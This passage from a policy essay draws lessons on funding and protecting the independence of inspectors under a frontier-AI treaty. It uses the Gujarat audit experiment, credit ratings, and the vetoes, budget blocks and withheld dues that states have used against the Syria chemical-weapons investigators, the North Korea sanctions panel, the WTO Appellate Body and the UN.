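- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had put 73 per cent of their readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

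These figures give a real example of a nearly worthless clean report. If 59 per cent of plants were over the limit and auditors reported only 7 per cent, at least 52 of every 93 clean reports (about 56 per cent) were wrong. A regulator who read a clean report had almost as much reason to suspect the plant as before. Day-to-day variation in pollution may explain some of the disagreement, but not why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

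Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just under the limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent at the same plants.

### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest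 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues defend the uncapped figure because those plants had long records of violations.

The reduction came from the plants that had polluted most, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The Board's penalties explain this fairly well, because only the worst offenders had much to fear from an honest report. The Board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where its inspectors found the plant at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the plant was less than 50 per cent over.

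A second experiment, on a sample that included these plants, tested whether more inspections would help. Recently retired Board staff roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year at each plant to four. The Board cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution. They suggest that the threat was too weak because any penalty was still several steps away. They estimated a reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations, which is not clearly different from the effect of the better audits given the uncertainty in both results, so the experiment does not show that inspections are ineffective.

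A later trial in Surat made the cost of polluting more certain. Factories there had installed devices that continuously sent readings of their particle emissions to the regulator, and half of them then joined a market in which plants trade permits to emit. According to J-PAL, these plants cut emissions by 20 to 30 per cent relative to those that stayed under the ordinary rules. Both groups had the devices, so the difference came from the market. For an AI agreement, this suggests that governments should decide the consequences of an undeclared training run before they spend heavily on measuring computation more precisely.

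The audit reform also did not reduce the number of missing reports. In 2009 and 2010, roughly 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit, under both the old rules and the new. An honest auditor cannot help if a plant never lets the auditor report, or if State A has left a data centre off its list.

### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leaders approved the reform in 2012. They then needed permission from the High Court, which had created the audit system, and the changes took effect only in 2015. The Board's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor Board staff can choose who audits a plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

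The Board left out the back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that officials still reviewed the audits themselves and sent nobody to repeat the measurements. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suggests that lack of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors may have contributed. A former official recalled that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up".

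Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures on how accurate the audits have been since 2015. The full set of reforms produced the 80 per cent improvement, and Gujarat may be getting much less from the part it adopted. In the model, random assignment and a fixed fee make an auditor less likely to lose business for an honest report, but without back-checks a false report is still unlikely to be discovered, so an auditor could still take a bribe.

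Other Indian states have been slower. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations on versions of the scheme but in 2019 still let plants certify themselves. The national government issued Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, twelve years after the researchers published their results. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* welcomes the possibility of random assignment under the rules but calls for pooled payment and strong penalties for misreporting. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that comes from how auditors are paid, which is the problem the experiment exposed.

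### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had done so since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. They used Moody's ratings as the benchmark because a general change in the bond market should have affected both agencies.

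Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to the same level. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. In the version published the next year, Jiang and colleagues (2012) found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This supports their explanation, because S&P stood to earn more from the higher-fee bonds and issuers of the lower-quality bonds had more to gain from a generous rating.

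The effect is real but much milder than the fabrication in Gujarat. Reputation may be part of the reason. A rating agency loses its business if investors stop believing it, so it had a strong reason to avoid inaccurate ratings even without back-checks. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, but point out that reputation without regulation hasn't been enough in recent American history.

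A higher rating is also not necessarily less accurate. A company that pays an agency may share more private information with it, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. Later comparisons don't clearly favour having investors pay. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. But Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Ratings evidently depend on other differences between agencies as well as on who pays.

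CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which raters' judgments leaned towards the positions of the investors who paid them, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Similarly, if State B paid for the inspection of State A, the inspectors might be too quick to find a breach. The American board that monitors Mexico's labour reform is open to the same suspicion, because one side pays for it and appoints it.

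Removing a bad incentive doesn't make a monitor competent. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas 2023) examines S&P's ratings of American subprime mortgage bonds after the market for new ones collapsed in 2007. S&P could no longer win fees by inflating these ratings, but it kept many of them far too high. In July 2008, analysts at UBS named 257 bonds that they expected to lose all their principal. S&P still rated 39 of them as investment grade. All 257 eventually lost their entire principal. Lucas blames decades in which S&P did not need to be good at analysis.

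That explanation is plausible but not proven, and Lucas is not impartial, since he wrote some of the UBS research used as the benchmark. S&P may also have been reluctant to admit its earlier mistakes, or to annoy banks that still brought it other business. But the warning applies to AI inspectors. If they can't estimate how much computation went into a model, they will still make mistakes when a neutral fund pays them, even if those mistakes are unbiased.

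### Factory audits

Many brands send auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct, and either the brand or the supplier pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied what makes these auditors report more or fewer violations in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. According to a summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), they analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world, and auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

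Audit teams also reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, when their members had less experience or training, and when all their members were men. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not show whether payment mattered more or less than training.

This is by far the largest of the three datasets, but nobody assigned the payers at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might have better factories, in which case their audits would be right to report fewer violations. The Gujarat researchers could rule this out because they had a second measurement of the same chimney.

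The result on repeat visits points to a trade-off for an AI monitor. Inspectors who know a data centre well should be better at noticing changes, but they may become friendly with its operators or check less carefully. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI monitor could keep a specialist on each site for several years and send a different team to repeat part of the work.

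### Which part of each reform deserves the credit

The Gujarat researchers introduced their changes together and say they can't separate the effects. They had too few plants to test each change alone, and they expected some changes to fail without the others. A central fund wouldn't help much if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and auditors whom nobody checked could accept a higher fee without doing better work.

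In the experiment, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else may have changed at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began checking plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate at those plants if one of their visits had recently been checked.

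The strongest clue comes from firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported more violations at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. The new system therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, and did not work only by attracting better ones. This is encouraging for anyone recruiting AI inspectors from a small pool of experts with ties to the industry.

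A reform in Italy gives better evidence on assignment. Mayors used to choose the auditors who examined their towns' accounts, but in 2011 the national government introduced random assignment as part of an austerity package. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that the rest of the package took effect immediately, while random assignment began in each town only when its current auditor's term ended. This let the researcher separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the other measures.

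*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found lasting improvements in towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments, mainly because the towns became better at raising taxes. The gains were largest where the risk of capture had been highest before the reform. They were also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so a monitor that gave up skill to gain independence could lose part of the benefit.

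None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of who pays the monitor from the effect of who chooses it. S&P's switch made the issuer a paying customer who could move to another agency, and the Gujarat experiment took both payment and choice away from the plants. The evidence for taking away the choice is stronger because Italy tested that change alone. Whether a party can stop the money or replace the monitor after a bad report may matter more than whether its money reaches the monitor. A fee that State A must pay whatever the inspectors find could be nearly as safe as money from a neutral source.

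### From companies to states

Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year, so a plant could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. A treaty body would normally have no competitor, so a state that objected to a strict inspector would have to complain to the body itself. Private evaluators whom AI developers hire are much more like the Gujarat auditors.

But a powerful state can hurt a monitor far more than a textile plant could, and pooling protects a monitor when each contributor is small. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 states each pay $1 million a year and that a state angered by a report has a 50 per cent chance of withholding its share. The monitor's expected loss from an honest report is $0.5 million, less than the $1 million that hiding was expected to cost in the first example. If State A instead pays $40 million of the $100 million, the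 expected loss from angering it is $20 million, and pooling no longer protects the monitor. An AI monitor that relied on the United States and China for most of its income would be in this position. The budget histories of existing treaty bodies may show whether states really use their contributions this way.

Gujarat also had an authority above the plants. The Board could disqualify an auditor or close a factory, and a court could order both sides to accept the audit system. Italy's government could impose random auditors on its mayors. Nobody can impose inspectors on the United States or China, so they would have to agree to random assignment in the treaty. This may be easier before the first inspection, when neither knows which of them an honest monitor will embarrass.

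Back-checks would be harder too. The engineering colleges could return ten days later and measure the same pollutants at the same chimney or outlet. If a second team reached State A's data centre ten days after the first, the training run might be over and the chips might be in use for customer services. The second team could repeat the work only if the first had secured the machines' records, or if on-site instruments had kept a log that State A could not alter.

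Rival intelligence services might provide some of the same discipline for free. If State B knows about the run from its own sources, a monitor that gives State A a clean report risks public embarrassment. However, State B may keep quiet to protect those sources, so exposure isn't certain. Having a separate team repeat a fixed share of inspections would be more reliable, but Gujarat had still not introduced this part of its approved reform by 2019.

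## How governments have used budgets and mandates against monitors

Governments have stopped or weakened several international bodies after unwelcome findings, usually without having to prove the findings wrong. If the monitoring body reported State A's undeclared training run, State A could withhold its dues or refuse to approve the next budget. It could keep giving voluntary money but earmark it for something harmless, such as training courses. It could block the appointment of new members when current members' terms end, or vote against renewing the body's mandate if the mandate has an expiry date. It could also leave the agreement.

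State A could make some of these moves alone but would need other governments' support for the rest. The cases below suggest that a monitor is most at risk when one government can act alone.

### Syria: an investigation that needed renewal

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It combined staff from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia, Syria's ally, supported it at the time.

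The mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October but left open the possibility of changing its position after seeing the team's next report. That report blamed the Syrian government for a major sarin attack. On 16 November, Russia vetoed another proposed extension, which 11 of the Council's 15 members supported.

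Japan then proposed extending the mandate by only 30 days, during which the Secretary-General would suggest changes to the team's structure and methods. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) records that the Council voted a few hours before the mandate ran out, with 12 members in favour, two against and one abstaining. Russia's vote against was a veto, so the investigation ended. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the Council should not rubber-stamp baseless accusations and that Russia would accept an extension only if the team corrected fundamental flaws.

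Russia had this power because the mandate had an expiry date. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

For the next seven months, the OPCW could still confirm that someone had used chemical weapons, but nobody had the job of naming those responsible. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* notes that these confirmed attacks went unattributed. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of whom has a veto, gave the OPCW the power to assign blame. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, records 82 votes in favour, 24 against and 26 abstentions.

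Russia next tried to stop the new team through the budget. Members normally approve the OPCW's budget by consensus, but in November 2018 Russia refused to accept one that funded these investigations. *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that the other members rejected Russian and Iranian amendments that would have removed most of the investigators' money, then passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. Russia denied that it was trying to paralyse the organisation and said it wanted a budget that everyone could accept.

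Russia had the same aim in both years and failed the second time because the rules let a majority decide. As a result of the vote, the treaty's members failed for the first time to agree on a final document at their five-yearly review.

### North Korea: a coalition replaces a UN panel

A UN panel of eight experts had reported on violations of the sanctions against North Korea since 2009. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed its annual renewal, and the panel closed on 30 April. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) notes that Russia cast the only vote against and China abstained.

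*Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that Nebenzia accused the panel of spreading "biased information" and serving Western policy. Russia had also proposed that the sanctions themselves should need renewal every year, which would have let any permanent member of the Council end them too. The United States refused, and joined France, Japan, South Korea and Britain in saying that Russia wanted to stop the panel from reporting Russia's own violations. Russia was using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, although the sanctions forbid North Korea to export arms. Whatever Russia's motive, it was able to close a panel that had reason to investigate it with a single vote.

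In October 2024, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. It published its first report on 29 May 2025, 13 months after the panel closed.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) can write more freely than the UN panel could. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) says Russia and China had used their positions in the UN system to keep violations by their own companies out of public reports. It also predicted that some of the MSMT's 11 members might go easy on China to protect their trade. The team's third report, in September 2026, gives little sign of that, though outsiders can't tell what the members may have left out. The report estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers abroad, nearly all of them in China and Russia, according to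 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*.

According to MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team tried to be fair by warning 35 countries before publication and printing replies that contained substantive new information. But it still depends on open sources and what its member governments supply, and all 11 governments support the sanctions. 38 North argues that Russian and Chinese experts, though often obstructive, had forced the old panel to defend its conclusions, which made those that survived more convincing.

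Some Security Council members appear to think the team lacks the authority of a body created by the Council, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The 11 governments themselves asked the Council in September to restore the old panel at its former strength. If State A closed an AI monitor, State B and its allies could set up a similar team to share satellite images and intelligence, but they would have lost any right to enter State A's data centres.

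### The WTO: blocked appointments

The WTO's Appellate Body is a court and not a monitor, but its history shows what happens when every government has to agree to each appointment. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and any WTO government could block a renewal or a new appointment.

In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea on the WTO's Appellate Body and publicly linked its decision to four cases that Chang had helped decide. *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (Hillman, 2017) describes earlier signs of pressure. Hillman served on the Appellate Body until 2011, when the trade press reported that US officials thought Hillman had not dissented aggressively enough. Hillman therefore has both inside knowledge and a personal stake in the argument.

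The United States then refused to fill vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. Two members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one member when an appeal needs three, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020). A month earlier, Third World Network reported, the United States had blocked the WTO's budget for 2020 and 2021. The conditions it set for releasing the budget would have let the WTO spend only 100,000 of the 791,000 Swiss francs set aside for Appellate Body members, enough for one dispute. The money set aside for members was a tiny part of a total budget of around 200 million francs a year, but it paid for the work the United States objected to.

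A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a court that cannot hear it because its seats are vacant, which stops the ruling from taking effect. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that governments have made 25 of these appeals "into the void". On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

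The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Hillman accepts that other members share some of these concerns but not the American tactic.

As with North Korea, other governments built a partial substitute. By March 2026, 61 WTO members had joined an arrangement that sends appeals between them to arbitration, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The arrangement had resolved two appeals by then, but it cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

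### The judicial trilemma

Chang's case illustrates a problem that two scholars, Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, called the "judicial trilemma" in 2017. They argue that an international court can fully have at most two of the following:

- independence, which means that judges decide on the facts and the law alone;
- accountability, which they measure mainly by whether judges need reappointment;
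- transparency, which means that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

Governments can punish a judge for a decision they dislike if the judge needs reappointment and they can see each vote. A court can protect its judges by hiding their votes, as the EU's Court of Justice does by publishing no dissents, although its judges serve renewable six-year terms. A court can also publish the votes but bar reappointment, as the European Court of Human Rights does with single nine-year terms. The WTO's Appellate Body allowed reappointment and usually left dissents unsigned, but only three members heard each case, so governments could easily guess who had written them.

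Suppose an AI agreement had nine panel members on renewable four-year terms, and three of them ruled on State A's training run. If they signed their opinions, State A would know whose second term to oppose. Leaving out the names would not hide much in such a small group. A single long term would protect them better and let them sign their opinions and explain any disagreement.

The European Court of Human Rights, which changed from renewable to single terms, offers some evidence for this. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, compared separate opinions from before and after the change. Judges on single terms wrote more separate opinions, more often criticised the states that had appointed them and defended those states less. Single terms don't remove all pressure, since a judge may still hope for a government job afterwards. In its 2014 resolution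 *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights*, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) accepted that states might still have some leverage over sitting judges.

There is also a case for allowing reappointment. Hermansen and Naurin (2022) argue that renewable terms at the EU's Court of Justice encourage judges to perform well and let governments hold them to account. But on their theory, governments reappoint judges who are able and willing to move the law in the direction those governments want. An inspector's reappointment should depend on how well they do the job, not on whether they please State A.

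Hillman objects that the trilemma oversimplifies accountability. A judge who answers equally to many states has less to fear from any one of them. Governments can also correct a court without threatening its judges, for example by adopting a binding interpretation of the disputed rule. Hillman still agrees with Dunoff and Pollack that independence should come first, and recommends longer single terms for the Appellate Body.

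Limiting members to a single term would not have kept the Appellate Body working, however, because the United States blocked new appointments as well as reappointments. An AI agreement would also need a way to fill seats when governments disagree, such as a two-thirds vote.

### Withheld dues

Assessed contributions are legal debts, but nobody can force a powerful state to pay them. The United States owed the UN $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The US share of the $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026 is 22 per cent, or about $760 million, so its regular-budget debt exceeds a year and a half of dues.

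Part of the US peacekeeping debt to the UN long predates the current administration. In 1994 Congress capped American payments at 25 per cent of peacekeeping costs, but the UN now assesses the United States at 26.15 per cent, so the debt grows each year even when the government pays everything Congress allows.

The United States has also used its dues to demand sweeping reforms. In August 2026 the administration told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million, its largest payment since it began making those demands. *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri and Lee, 2026) reports that $125 million of this was for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. When a member pays late and chooses which operations to fund, its dues become much like earmarked donations.

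The United States is responsible for about 11 per cent of the WTO's budget. In March 2025 an American delegate told a budget meeting that payments were on hold during a review of all international organisations, according to TRT World's *US pauses WTO contributions as Trump cuts global spending*. The United States paid later that year but was again listed as a late payer by March 2026. Portfolio's *Elmaradt az Egyesült Államok gigászi befizetése, példátlan válságba sodródott a világszervezet* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the WTO then planned to cut its 2026 spending from 204.9 million francs to 183.4 million until the money arrived. It planned to abolish 39 temporary posts, freeze the hiring of fixed-term staff and rely more on interns.

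WTO members more than a year behind on their contributions lose the right to chair WTO bodies and to see some official documents. In March, these penalties applied to 29 members, including the United States and Russia. They are unlikely to worry a government that no longer values its role in the organisation. The US Trade Representative said the same month that the WTO would play only a limited part in American trade policy.

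The 2025 pause in US dues to the WTO came from a general review of spending, and nothing above shows that a particular report prompted it. An AI monitor could lose its funding in the same way, even if no government objected to its work, so it needs protection from ordinary budget politics as well as from retaliation.

### Equal shares, national grants and voluntary gifts

Canada, Mexico and the United States must pay equal shares of the North American environmental commission's budget. This stops the richest member from dominating the budget, but any of the three could still cut it by a third by withholding its share. If the shares are fixed sums, inflation can slowly have a similar effect, because at 3 per cent a year they lose about a quarter of their value in ten years.

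Equal funding also did not protect the commission's investigations from the votes of the three environment ministers. The Environmental Law Institute's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* (2023), a review written for the commission, reports that 11 of the 28 complaints filed from 1995 to 2000 led to a published factual record, compared with two of the 14 filed from 2013 to 2018. However, two of the later complaints were still open. Weaker complaints and the ministers' votes may each explain some of the fall.

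The labour side of the USMCA depends much more on one government. Congress provided $180 million for labour reform and technical assistance in Mexico, plus further money for American monitoring and enforcement. Legis1 reports that the US Labor Department still awarded $23.4 million in January 2026 for projects to strengthen Mexican labour enforcement. These projects focus on industries that compete with American businesses. Although that is a fair use of American money, it is a poor basis for a monitor that both countries are supposed to trust.

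The IAEA's members owe assessed contributions to its regular budget, which pays for most inspections. Voluntary contributions support much of its technical help to poorer countries, and donors can add money for particular tasks. Voluntary funding lets the agency respond to something new before its members agree on a larger budget. But if an AI monitor paid for routine inspections with voluntary contributions, a donor could end them by no longer contributing.

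A government may cut a monitor's funding even when it values the monitor. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, October 2026) points out that the State Department had identified both agencies as directly advancing US national security.

### Leaving

In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from many international bodies, including more than 30 in the UN system. A state that leaves a body stops owing new dues but gives up its vote on the body's budget and leadership, while a state that only withholds its dues keeps its seat and builds up a debt.

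Governments can also put a whole agreement in doubt without leaving it. At a joint review on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form. The agreement remains in force while negotiations continue, but its labour monitors can no longer count on it lasting long term.

The threat to leave is especially serious for frontier AI because so few countries develop it. If one of them left, the monitor would lose both that country's dues and the right to inspect there. An agreement could at least require a year's notice, with inspections and payments continuing until the notice period ends. The departing country might ignore that requirement, but the other parties would then have a clear breach to respond to.

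### Who can stop the money, and how fast

| Source of money | Who can stop it | How fast | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Any member that refuses to pay; also any member that can block the budget | At the next payment date | Penalties are slow and may not matter to a large state |
| Voluntary contributions | Each donor | When the current gift ends | Donors choose the work they pay for |
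| Levy on AI companies | The government that collects it | As soon as it keeps the receipts or changes its law | Income depends on the industry under inspection |
| Endowment | Nobody, once donors have paid, unless a government freezes the assets | Slowly, if at all | Very large first payment |
| Reserve | Nobody, once members have paid in | It runs out | It only buys time |

A levy wouldn't rely on yearly gifts, but if State A collected it from its own developers and passed it on, State A could withhold the money as easily as its dues. To prevent this, companies would have to pay the monitor directly. The monitor would then get its income from the industry it watches. The audit experiments suggest this is less dangerous if companies can neither choose their inspectors nor refuse to pay them.

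An endowment gives the most protection but is the hardest to raise. If investments earned 4 per cent a year after inflation, a body that spent $100 million a year would need $2.5 billion. Governments might hesitate to give so much to an organisation with no track record, and they would find it hard to discipline it if it wasted money.

### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitoring body spends $100 million a year and has a reserve of $30 million. State A, which pays 40 per cent of the budget, stops paying. The body is then $40 million short each year, and its reserve lasts nine months. If the agreement had capped every party's share at 22 per cent, the shortfall would be $22 million a year and the reserve would last about 16 months. This assumes that the body spends evenly through the year and that every other party pays on time.

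| Who withholds | Yearly shortfall | Reserve lasts, with no cuts | Reserve lasts, if the body cuts spending by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party paying 40% | $40m | 9 months | 12 months |
| One party paying 22% | $22m | 16 months | 30 months |
| Two parties paying 22% each | $44m | 8 months | 11 months |

The cap shifts $18 million a year in contributions to the other parties, who may resent paying more so that a richer state can pay less. It also gives the monitor little protection if more than one large contributor withholds money. The United States and China pay 22 and 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and both could easily withhold similar shares from an AI monitor, since each might dislike inspections of its own laboratories more than it valued inspections of the other's.

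Sixteen months would probably be long enough to finish and publish an investigation, but not to outlast a hostile government. The body would need an $88 million reserve to cover a 22 per cent share for a four-year presidential term without cuts.

### When withholding money is legitimate

Governments have good reasons to want control over a monitor's budget. Their taxpayers fund it, voters can't remove its staff, and an organisation with guaranteed income may grow complacent. The United States reasonably asked in November 2019 whether the way the Appellate Body's members were paid affected how they worked. USTR said its concern was the pay structure, not any particular member. A monitor that inspected carelessly or wrote reports to suit State B would also deserve to lose support.

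How a government responds to an offer of reform helps show whether it is seeking accountability or retaliating. Japan's 2017 proposal would have kept the Syria investigation open for 30 days while the Secretary-General prepared changes to its methods, and Russia still vetoed it. If Russia wanted better methods, it would have lost little by waiting a month, though it could argue that it had already refused a short extension and wanted the flaws corrected first. The United States has a somewhat stronger case at the WTO because it had complained about specific rulings for years, but it too has kept the whole court closed while reform talks continue.

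The parties to an AI agreement could control the budget jointly, with no single party in charge of it. They could approve spending by a two-thirds vote for several years at a time and give outside auditors full access to the accounts. If State A thought the inspectors were biased, it could ask for an independent review of their methods and try to persuade the others to cut the next budget, but it would still owe its dues for the current one.

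## How AI panels and evaluators have worked so far

The bodies that already assess frontier AI for governments are so new that they have faced few disputes over funding or mandates. The members of the UN's scientific panel took office in February 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's rules on the most capable models until that August. None of these bodies has yet judged whether a state kept an agreement on frontier AI, but they have had to find out what happens inside AI companies, as a monitor would.

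### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add a shorter brief on any subject they think needs one. They may not prescribe policies or cover military AI.

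The panel's job is to bring together existing research. Members may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives them no right to demand documents from a company or government or to inspect a model. If State A secretly trained a model, the panel could write about it only after somebody else had produced the evidence, and not at all if the model was military.

The Secretary-General chose the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the panel's *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China have two members each, although the United States voted against the appointments, which passed 117 to 2. Under the WTO's consensus rule, the US objection would have blocked them.

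The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so no government could reject just one of them. Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert Russia had nominated. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Ukraine's representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and so might have a conflict of interest.

### How much influence governments wanted

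During the negotiations, developing countries asked for a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. This account comes from *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who represented one side in the talks, a bloc of 134 developing countries. Iran went further and wanted the selection of experts to stay "firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press.

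An early draft had an independent committee select the panel's members. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* explains that the June 2025 draft replaced that committee with a list from the Secretary-General. In the final text, governments vote on the list and can question the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, but they have no say over what the panel writes.

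The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives governments much more control. They help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers. A government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dismiss the science later. But an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and a report on frontier AI that took so long would describe models no longer in use. Oweke warns that a panel can also fail by becoming so isolated from governments that they ignore it.

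Negotiators agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Even so, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. One argument for including them is that companies do or fund much of the research on AI, and a panel without anyone from industry might misread that research. To guard against conflicts of interest, the final resolution requires candidates to disclose them at nomination and throughout their terms. The June 2025 draft, also titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, only encouraged disclosure. The final resolution does not require anyone to publish what candidates and members disclose.

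Governments could not agree on detailed working rules either, and left the panel to write its own. After the appointment vote in February, Britain's representative urged the new members to decide how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### Donors and the secretariat

The founding resolution gives the panel no assessed contributions. The UN must provide secretariat support from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The panel's first report, published in July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without them, but did not give the amounts.

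Spain had also led the negotiations on the founding resolution, together with Costa Rica, and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly in June that this meeting had been vital and asked governments to keep funding others like it, according to a transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). Such a request does little harm when the panel assesses a technology, but a compliance monitor that relied on governments in the same way could have to ask State A for funding.

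The secretariat is another weak point. Oweke says governments did not want to give it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the many UN agencies that work on AI. Staff from several agencies helped with the July report, but the Office coordinates the secretariat and handles its fundraising and communications. To protect the panel's scientific work, the three people who help with drafting and editing come from the United Nations University and take instructions on content from the panel.

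The General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel's mandate. The panel is safer from closure than the UN's Syria investigators were, because the Security Council's permanent members have no veto in the Assembly and the resolution sets no date on which the panel closes if governments fail to agree.

### The critique of July 2026

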